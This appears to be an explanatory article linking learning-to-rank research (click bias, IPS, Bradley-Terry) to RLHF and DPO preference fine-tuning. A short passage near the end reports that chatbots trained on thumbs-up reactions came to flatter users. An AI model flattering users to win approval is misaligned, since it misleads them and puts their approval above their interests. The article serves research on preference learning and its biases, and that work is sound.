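# What learning-to-rank research implies for preference-based language model alignment

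## How search ranking and preference fine-tuning pose the same problem

Learning to rank is the branch of information retrieval that trains systems to put search results in a good order. It developed around web search, where thousands of pages may match a query and the user will look at perhaps ten. Preference fine-tuning is a stage in building a chatbot. People, or models standing in for them, compare a language model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they preferred. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less prone to harmful or false answers, so it is a method of alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend.

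Search ranking and preference fine-tuning both start from judgements that one item is better than another for a given request, and both often minimise the same loss function on those judgements. Ranking researchers had about twenty years' experience with such data by the time language-model developers began to collect it in bulk. Developers can reuse more of that experience for the model that scores answers than for the model that writes them, because scoring answers is very similar to ranking search results and writing them is less so.

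### Ordering search results

A learning-to-rank system takes a query and a set of candidate documents, gives each document a numerical score, and sorts the documents by score. The scoring function computes these scores, and a model that scores items in this way is called a ranker. A ranker only orders the documents it receives and does not create new ones. It uses features that describe how well a document fits the query. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) gives as examples the number of words the query shares with the document, the number it shares with the page's title, and the page's PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to it. Training adjusts the scoring function until it sorts documents correctly for queries to which people have supplied the right answer.

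A search engine can learn to rank from grades that paid judges give each document for each query. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010), a Microsoft technical report, uses five grades, from 0 to 4. A search engine can also learn from clicks, which cost almost nothing to record. Joachims argued that clicks show only relative preferences, because users click on the most promising of the links they see. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and seventh results. If she read from the top, she saw the second result and skipped it, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Click logs therefore provide comparisons, the same kind of data that preference fine-tuning uses.

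To measure how good an order is, researchers commonly use normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each document contributes a gain that grows steeply with its grade $l$, divided by a discount that grows with its position $i$. The sum over the top $T$ positions is the DCG, and dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{2^{l_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ order}}$$

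Suppose a ranker returns four documents whose grades, from the top, are 2, 3, 0 and 1.

| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The DCG is 7.85. The best order, 3, 2, 1, 0, would have scored 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.39, so the NDCG is 0.84. The list has two pairs of neighbouring documents in the wrong order. Swapping the top two raises NDCG to 0.99, while swapping the bottom two adds less than 0.01.

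NDCG is hard to train on because it changes only when the order of the documents changes. A small change in one document's score usually leaves the order the same, but a larger one can make two documents trade places, and NDCG then jumps. Burges describes the metric as everywhere either flat or discontinuous as a function of the scores. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, therefore has no useful slope to follow. Ranking researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the ranking error they care about.

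### From scores to preferences

Many surrogate losses come from statistical models of choice. The simplest of these is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a score $s$ and that the probability of preferring one item to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(s_1-s_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

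Here $x$ is the query or prompt. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a query changes no prediction. Training a scoring function on this model maximises the probability of the observed choices by minimising $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ over pairs with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$.

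The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ items numbered in their ranked order,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Under the Plackett-Luce model, if three items score 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks first with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the full order has a probability of about 0.49. With two items, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

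Both models give each item a single score, and real judgements do not always fit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, points to annotators who want different things, and to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as can happen when a different attribute decides each comparison. Burges had already noticed that a pairwise loss can be trained on such circular judgements from a confused judge. The resulting scores can only be a compromise, because no set of scores can reproduce a circular preference.

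### Fine-tuning on human preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of that response to a prompt $x$. The distribution over all possible responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is usually written $\pi(y\mid x)$.

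The standard way to tune a policy on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model also served as the reference policy, a fixed model that later training was meant to stay close to.

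They then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank them. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model whose final layer they had replaced so that it gave a prompt and response a single score. The loss was $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, averaged over the pairs. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so they shifted the scores to make the labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

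The way this step batches pairs has a direct forerunner in search. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one batch prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair. Burges describes the same reduction in training RankNet, an earlier ranker with the same loss. Summing each document's contributions over all its pairs before updating the model cut training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents per query to nearly linear.

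The reward model correctly predicted the choices of labellers outside its training group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

In the last stage the policy wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards higher scores. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves the model's general abilities, the objective is

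$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward strange responses that the reward model never saw in training and scores too highly. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

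### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF needs a second model and a reinforcement-learning loop that many teams found hard to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that avoids both by using the exact solution to the objective above.

Fix a prompt. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising

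$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it turns the expression into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^{*}$: the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled.

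Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term is the same for every response to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry looks only at differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit score, $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $s_\theta$ for its implicit score, the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score put in:

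$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The same cancellation occurs in each fraction of the Plackett-Luce formula, so DPO also has a version for ranked lists. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in the form that DPO substitutes, differing from it only by a constant for each prompt.

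With $\beta=0.1$, a 73% preference requires the winning response to lead by 1 in implicit score. The log of the odds between the two responses must then change by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. For a winning response of 200 tokens, this happens if each token becomes about 5% more likely while the losing response's probability stays the same.

### From RankSVM to post-training in 2026

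Researchers used pairwise losses to train search rankers before applying them to language models. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM (RankSVM) on comparisons taken from clicks, and reported better results than Google's for one group of users after a couple of hundred training examples. In 2005, Microsoft researchers followed with RankNet, which uses the logistic function to turn a score difference into a probability. According to the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, RankSVM has a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the better document leads by a set margin, while RankNet has a logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Descendants of RankNet were winning ranking competitions by 2010.

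Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, and to later work on summarising text. Their 2022 reward model uses RankNet's loss on pairs drawn from ranked lists. A year later, DPO used that loss to train the policy directly. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023.

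In 2026 preference tuning is one of several stages of post-training. Another is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program can confirm that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, lists open models from the second half of 2025 that still relied on DPO or a close relative. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with it after supervised fine-tuning, on responses that include the model's reasoning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-adjusted version of DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lambert notes that in most modern uses of DPO, a strong model supplies the preferences instead of people. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that could produce better results. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it concerns DPO more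 than preference data in general. Programs can't check tone, tact or the quality of an essay in the same way, so people or models still have to compare answers for those qualities.

### A ranker and a policy

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) maps preference fine-tuning onto search ranking by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents, and the implicit score as the ranker's score. Under this mapping, DPO is the pairwise logistic loss applied to lists of two responses, and any other ranking loss becomes a candidate for training a language model. Some of these correspondences hold better than others, and using the same loss does not by itself make the two problems the same.

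| Search ranking | Preference fine-tuning | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompt | Close |
| Candidate document | Sampled response | Documents exist before the query arrives; the model writes responses after it |
| Relevance grade | Rating of a response | Close |
| Click | Comparison or user rating | Both give evidence of quality, with different distortions |
| Ranker | Reward model | Exact |
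| Ranker | Policy, by way of its implicit score | Holds for the loss, not for how the model is used |
| Page of sorted results | Usually a single response | Weak |

A reward model is a ranker. It scores each finished response, and the responses can then be sorted by score. The score of one response can also rise without changing the others.

Unlike a ranker's scores, a policy's probabilities over all possible responses must sum to one, a constraint that Rafailov and colleagues include explicitly in their theory. If one response becomes more likely, others must become less likely, including responses that no labeller ever saw. People also use a policy to write text rather than to sort items.

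The order that DPO trains can differ from the order of how likely the policy is to write each response. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.60 and response B a probability of 0.01, and training changes these to 0.50 and 0.05. B's probability has risen fivefold and A's has fallen, so the implicit score puts B first, but the model still writes A ten times as often as B. Treating the policy as a ranker is a legitimate way to design a loss, but ranking theory does not establish whether the model will then write better answers.

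Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) prefer a different analogy in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. In large search engines, a fast retriever pulls a few candidates from the whole collection, and a slower reranker then reads each one alongside the query and orders them. In their analogy, the policy is the retriever, the set of all possible texts is the collection, and the reward model is the reranker. Sampling several responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest is then retrieval followed by reranking. Preference training resembles distillation, in which the reranker's outputs are used to train the retriever.

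Jin and colleagues support their analogy by showing that a retriever and a mathematics model both succeed more often when allowed more attempts. This is thin evidence, since extra attempts can never lower such a score for any system. They also concede that generating text token by token differs from retrieving documents. Still, their analogy correctly treats the policy as the source of candidates, so it is the better guide to which responses to sample and compare. Liu and colleagues' version is more useful for choosing a loss, because it specifies which number to put into the formula.

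## Correcting click data for how results were displayed

A click log records which results users chose from those they saw, and what they saw depended on how the search engine ordered the results. A good page at the bottom of the list can therefore get fewer clicks than a mediocre one at the top. Researchers call this distortion presentation bias, and the field that tries to remove it is unbiased learning to rank. Its main method estimates how likely users were to see each result and gives extra weight to clicks on results that few users saw. The method is provably correct under certain assumptions and performs well in simulations, but it has not reliably produced better rankings on logs from a large commercial search engine.

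### Eye-tracking and swapped results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first much more often. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers had judges compare the results for relevance, and for some students they secretly swapped the top two. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

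| Order on the page | Result the judges preferred | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked it in 34 searches and the second in 2. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked the first more often, in 15 searches compared with 9. The numbers are small, but both relevance and position clearly mattered. The researchers concluded that users trust the search engine to put the best result first, and named this trust bias.

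Another group of students received Google's results in reverse order. Their average click was at rank 4.03, compared with 2.66 for students who saw the normal order, so users do notice bad results. But they also clicked on worse results. Among clicks in the top five, the chosen result ranked 3.27 on average in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.67 for the other students. This fits Joachims's earlier argument that clicks show only relative preferences.

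Those preferences proved fairly accurate. His rule of preferring a clicked result to the skipped ones above it agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. But as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, the rule can only produce preferences that contradict the order on the page. A ranker trained only on these preferences tends to reverse the original order.

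### Models of how users click

To correct clicks, researchers need a model of how they arise. Most start from the examination hypothesis: a user clicks a result if and only if she examines it and finds it relevant. If $C$, $E$ and $R$ stand for click, examination and relevance, each either 1 or 0, then

$$C = E\cdot R$$

The position-based model adds the assumption that examination depends only on the rank $k$ at which the result appears:

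$$P(C=1\mid q,d,k)=\theta_k\,\rho_{q,d}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that a user examines rank $k$, and $\rho_{q,d}$ is the probability that she finds document $d$ relevant to query $q$. The number $\theta_k$ is a propensity, the probability that a user saw an item and so could give feedback on it.

The cascade model instead describes a user who reads from the top, clicks the first relevant result and leaves. Numbering the results by rank,

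$$P(C_k=1)=\rho_k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\rho_j)$$

The product is the probability that the user reaches rank $k$, which depends on the results above it. If the top result has a relevance of 0.9, only 10% of users reach the second, but if it has a relevance of 0.2, 80% do. The position-based model uses the same propensity for rank 2 in both cases. However, the cascade model allows only one click per search, and Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, counted at least two clicks in 13% of searches in logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Most corrections use the position-based model, largely because it is simple.

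### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose a developer scores a new ranker by adding up the ranks at which it places the relevant documents, so that a lower total is better. Writing $\lambda_d$ for the new rank of document $d$, the true loss for one search is

$$L=\sum_d \lambda_d R_d$$

The developer does not know $R_d$, only $C_d$. If she puts clicks in place of relevance, then on average over what the user examines she gets

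$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_d \lambda_d C_d\Big]=\sum_d \lambda_d\,\theta_{k(d)}R_d$$

where $k(d)$ is the rank at which the old ranker displayed the document. A relevant document counts for less the further down users are to look for it, and collecting more clicks does not change this average.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each click by the propensity of its position. The propensities then cancel:

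$$\hat L_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\sum_d \frac{\lambda_d C_d}{\theta_{k(d)}},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_{\mathrm{IPS}}\big]=\sum_d \frac{\lambda_d\,\theta_{k(d)}R_d}{\theta_{k(d)}}=L$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, although any one search may give a value that is too high or too low. The proof requires a propensity above zero for every relevant document. Unclicked documents add nothing to the sum, so the developer does not need to know whether a user rejected a result or never saw it.

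Suppose users always look at rank 1 but look at rank 4 only a quarter of the time. They click document A, at rank 1, in 40% of searches and document B, at rank 4, in 15%.

| Document | Rank | Propensity | Click rate | IPS estimate | Estimate with propensity clipped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A looks better by raw clicks, but dividing by the propensity shows that 60% of the users who saw B clicked it, so B should come first.

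The correction adds noise because counting each click on B four times magnifies chance fluctuations in the number of clicks. After 100 searches, the standard error is about 0.14 for B's estimate and 0.05 for A's, which leaves roughly one chance in eleven that the two come out in the wrong order. Developers often reduce the noise by clipping, which replaces any propensity below a threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, B's estimate falls to 0.30, and B is again ranked below A. Any threshold above 0.375 has that effect in this example, and collecting more data makes the wrong order more certain.

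Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tested IPS on simulated clicks, where they knew which results were relevant. Their simulated users examined rank $k$ with probability $1/k$ and sometimes clicked irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the ranker trained with IPS approached the quality of one trained on judges' complete ratings, while the uncorrected ranker barely improved. On small datasets, though, plain IPS did worse than no correction, and clipping helped. Overestimating small propensities was tolerable, but underestimating them could do real harm, so it is safer to overestimate them.

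They also trained rankers on about 7,200 clicks from a search engine for scientific articles. They compared two rankers on live traffic by mixing their results on one page and counting which ranker's results drew more clicks. The IPS ranker won on 95 queries against the uncorrected one, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the correction can work outside a simulation, though it comes from one fairly small search engine.

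When clicks are scarce, IPS estimates are noisy, and training on them can produce a ranker that is worse than the one it replaces. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) addresses this by training the new ranker to maximize a lower confidence bound on its performance instead of the estimate itself. The new ranker is then very likely to be at least as good as the current one if users behave as the click model assumes. The thesis also presents a method with a guarantee that does not depend on the click model.

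### Where the propensities come from

The most direct way to measure propensities is to move results around at random. Take the result that would normally come first and, for some users, swap it with the result at rank $k$. The document is the same in both places, so its relevance cancels when its two click rates are divided:

$$\frac{\text{click rate at rank } k}{\text{click rate at rank } 1}=\frac{\theta_k\,\rho}{\theta_1\,\rho}=\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_1}$$

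If users click these results 40% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 4, then $\theta_4$ is a quarter of $\theta_1$. Ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change which ranker gets the best score. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran such swaps for a week on their article search engine, down to rank 21, and found that the smallest propensity was about 0.12. However, the swaps give some users worse results while the experiment runs.

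Intervention harvesting avoids the experiment by computing the same ratios from old logs. It uses documents that appeared at different ranks for the same query, for instance because the company was comparing two rankers. This only works if the documents moved for reasons unrelated to their relevance. If a ranker promotes a news page on the day people want to read it, the page's click rate rises partly because of that interest, but the calculation attributes the whole rise to position.

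Both methods usually produce one set of propensities for everyone. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, show that this biases the relevance estimates when users differ in both what they search for and how far down they read. Suppose only one user issues a certain query, and she examines the second result 50% of the time, while the average user does so 40% of the time. Dividing her clicks by 0.4 instead of 0.5 overstates the second result's relevance by a quarter. Giving every user a separate propensity would fix this, but some propensities would be tiny, making the estimates very noisy. Niu and colleagues instead average the propensities of the users who issue each query. They prove that the resulting estimates are unbiased and less noisy than those based on individual propensities.

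### Trust bias and results that nobody saw

IPS corrects for results that users did not look at. It does not correct for users who look at a poor result and click it anyway because it comes first. To include such clicks, let $\epsilon^+_k$ be the probability that a user clicks a relevant result she has examined at rank $k$, and $\epsilon^-_k$ the probability that she clicks an irrelevant one. Then

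$$P(C=1\mid q,d,k)=\theta_k\big[\epsilon^+_k\rho_{q,d}+\epsilon^-_k(1-\rho_{q,d})\big]=a_k\,\rho_{q,d}+b_k$$

$$a_k=\theta_k(\epsilon^+_k-\epsilon^-_k),\qquad b_k=\theta_k\,\epsilon^-_k$$

If mistaken clicks are equally common at every rank, IPS still puts documents in the right order on average, because the mistakes add the same amount to every estimate. Trust bias makes them more common near the top, so the added amount differs by rank and dividing cannot remove it. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), by Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, proposes an affine correction, which subtracts as well as divides. It replaces each click $C$ with $(C-b_k)/a_k$, whose average is exactly $\rho_{q,d}$.

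In the earlier example, suppose that users click every relevant result at rank 1 and a quarter of the irrelevant ones. Document A's click rate of 0.40 then corresponds to a relevance of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, half the IPS estimate. A document at rank 4 with a click rate of 0.075 and no mistaken clicks has a relevance of 0.30, so it should rank above A, but IPS would put it below.

The affine correction requires two numbers for each rank instead of one, and its accuracy depends on how accurate those numbers are. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) models examination and trust as separate sources of bias, and adds a penalty to the ranking loss when information about either leaks into the learned scores. In tests with simulated clicks on a Yahoo dataset, the method reached an NDCG of 0.756 with position bias alone, compared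 with 0.751 for the best competitor. With trust bias as well, it reached 0.740, compared with 0.715 for a method that corrects only for position. Treating trust separately therefore improves ranking when trust bias is present, at least for simulated users who behave as the model assumes.

Correcting for documents that the search engine never displayed, a problem called selection bias, is harder. These documents have a propensity of zero and receive no clicks to reweight. Likewise, people cannot compare chatbot responses that no model has written. One solution is to add some randomness to the rankings, so that every candidate sometimes appears, and to average the propensity over the possible rankings. If a document appears at rank 4 in a fifth of searches and otherwise not at all, its propensity is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and each click on it counts twenty times. In *Correcting for Selection Bias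 in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), Ovaisi and colleagues avoid propensities by adapting a two-stage method that the economist James Heckman developed for non-random samples. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva object in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2026) that this approach assumes a linear ranker, which is too simple for many search engines.

### Telling relevance from position

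Search engines usually put the documents they consider most relevant at the top. Relevance and position then vary together in the logs, and it can be impossible to tell which caused the clicks. Suppose A always appears at rank 1 and B always at rank 4, with the same click rates as before. If $\theta_4$ is 0.25, B's relevance is 0.60 and B is better than A. If $\theta_4$ is 0.75, B's relevance is 0.20 and B is worse. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so the model is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited logs could not show which explanation is correct.

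This matters most for methods that learn relevance and position effects together from ordinary logs. A popular one is the two-tower model, which companies such as Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have used. One part computes a relevance score $s_{q,d}$ from the document's features, another computes a number $u_k$ from its position, and their sum predicts the click:

$$P(C=1\mid q,d,k)=\sigma(u_k+s_{q,d})$$

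After training, engineers drop the position part and rank by $s_{q,d}$ alone. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this is possible. If each document appears at only one rank, adding any constant to $u_k$ and subtracting it from the scores of all the documents at that rank leaves every prediction unchanged. If a document appears at two ranks, both ranks must have the same constant. Ranks can also be linked indirectly. If one document appears at ranks 1 and 2 and another at ranks 2 and 3, all three ranks share one constant, which no longer affects the order.

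The model is also approximately identifiable if documents with nearly the same features, rather than identical documents, appear at different ranks and the scoring function changes smoothly with the features. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke confirmed this with a million simulated searches based on data from Microsoft's Bing. When the rankings never varied, a model with a separate relevance parameter for every query and document failed to recover the right position effects, but models that scored documents by their features succeeded. However, adding features makes close matches between documents rarer, and removing them can leave the model unable to describe relevance properly.

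Other researchers had found that the better the ranker that collected the clicks, the worse the two-tower model trained on them. One explanation was confounding, since a good ranker makes position and relevance correlate. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that this correlation alone does no harm, because the old ranker has no effect on what the model learns if the model is identifiable and can describe users' behaviour exactly. The old ranker does distort training when the model's errors correlate with position. Suppose it used a helpful feature, such as a rule about trusted websites, that the new model lacks. Documents near the top then get more clicks than the new model's relevance estimates predict, so training overestimates the effect of position.

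To test this, they gave the old ranker all 136 features in the dataset and the two-tower model only 100. The estimated position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the old rankings became less random. They also found that the earlier experiments had introduced the same problem of hidden information by sorting documents by the judges' grades to imitate a good ranker. No model can predict those grades perfectly from the features. They propose weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability that the old ranker showed that document at that rank. The weights reduced the old ranker's influence when its rankings contained some randomness, but had no effect when the rankings never varied. The weights also could not correct the errors caused by the missing features.

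Islam and colleagues first predict each document's old rank from its features. The difference between the actual and predicted rank is the part of the old ranking that the features do not explain. They multiply this difference by the features and use the result as an extra input when they model the clicks. The method requires no propensities or random swaps, and it beat existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. However, it relies on the old ranking having been noisier for some kinds of documents than for others.

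*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) tries to measure the ambiguity instead of removing it. Its model outputs a probability distribution, not a single number, for each relevance and propensity, so developers can see which estimates remain uncertain given the clicks. The paper acknowledges that the width of these distributions is only a rough guide to uncertainty, because the training objective can in theory shrink them to a single point.

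### The Baidu study

Researchers have tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks, because few companies publish their logs. In 2022, however, Baidu released more than 1.2 billion searches with clicks, along with experts' relevance grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. The researchers who released the data tried four corrections, and none did better overall than a ranker trained on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues doubted the experiment, because putting the documents in random order scored higher than every ranker in it. They removed the placeholder documents that made up about a fifth of the data, trained better language models to represent the text, and tested the corrections again.

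The table gives some of the results as DCG over the top ten positions. A pointwise loss is computed for each document separately, and a listwise loss for the whole page. The dual learning algorithm is a version of IPS that learns the propensities and the ranker at the same time. The third column shows results from training only a small ranker on the corrected clicks, using features from a fixed language model. The last column shows results from training the whole language model on the corrected clicks.

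| Loss | Correction | Small ranker | Whole language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| Pointwise | IPS | 7.44 | 6.30 |
| Listwise | None | 7.84 | 8.48 |
| Listwise | IPS | 7.89 | 7.45 |
| Listwise | Dual learning algorithm | 7.89 | 7.80 |

For the small ranker, the corrections changed little, and the choice of loss mattered more. LambdaRank, the best loss in the study, scored 8.23 without any correction. For the whole language model, the two-tower correction helped, but IPS and the dual learning algorithm made the rankings much worse. BM25, a decades-old formula based on the words that a query and a document share, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, including those that took the BM25 score as an input.

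The corrections did improve click prediction, so position bias was present and the methods captured at least some of it. Four ways of estimating the propensities also gave similar results, so Hager, Deffayet and colleagues think the model was probably identifiable. But they suspect that documents in these logs moved between ranks for reasons related to context, which could have biased all four estimates in the same way.

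Two other explanations for the gap between predicting clicks and ranking well seem more likely. Users and expert graders may want different things from a page, in which case even a perfect correction for position would not reproduce the experts' order. The test data also differed from the training data. The clicks covered only the top ten results, while the experts graded documents from the top thousand candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. Only 13% of the test queries appeared in the training clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues stress that the findings concern one dataset, but it is the largest public one of its kind, and the findings show that a method that succeeds in simulation may not work on real clicks.

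In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for both explanations. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, label about 2.6 million query-document pairs, and compared rankers trained on its labels with rankers trained on clicks. Clicks worked better for frequent queries, where many results match the query's words and users' choices also reflect a page's authority and quality. The language model's labels worked better for less frequent queries, where clicks are sparse. Adding clearly irrelevant documents to the training data improved the click-trained rankers, as we would expect if training on only the top results had hurt them.

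Combining the two sources, weighted according to how often people issued the query, improved rankings for both frequent and infrequent queries. Labels from a language model aren't affected by how users browse, but the order in which documents are presented can still affect them. Yu and colleagues note that language models may judge a document differently depending on where it appears in a long input, particularly if it is in the middle.

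## Correcting ratings and user reactions to chatbot answers

Someone who compares two chatbot answers usually reads both, so comparisons mostly avoid the main problem with click logs, where users never looked at many of the results. Raters may still favour whichever answer they read first (presentation bias), but developers can remove most of this bias by randomising the order. Raters may also favour long, neatly formatted or flattering answers by more than those features add to quality (content bias). Randomising the order doesn't remove content bias, because the answer has the same features wherever it appears. Removing it requires a decision about which features should count.

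Deployed chatbots also collect thumbs-up clicks, heart reactions and similar signals. When developers trained on these signals, the resulting chatbots flattered users or said goodbye too readily. Most users never react, and so far researchers have corrected for the missing reactions only in simulations.

### Which answer comes first

Suppose answer A's true score is 0.3 higher than B's, and raters add 0.5 to whichever answer they read first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, A wins 57.0% overall, close to the 57.4% it would win without the bias.

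Now suppose order has no effect, but raters add 0.5 to the longer answer, which is B. A then trails by 0.2 in both orders and wins 45% of the time. Shuffling the answers does not remove this bias, and a reward model trained on these comparisons learns to score the worse answer higher.

| Bias | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| 0.5 for the first answer | 69.0% | 45.0% | 57.0% |
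| 0.5 for the longer answer, B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

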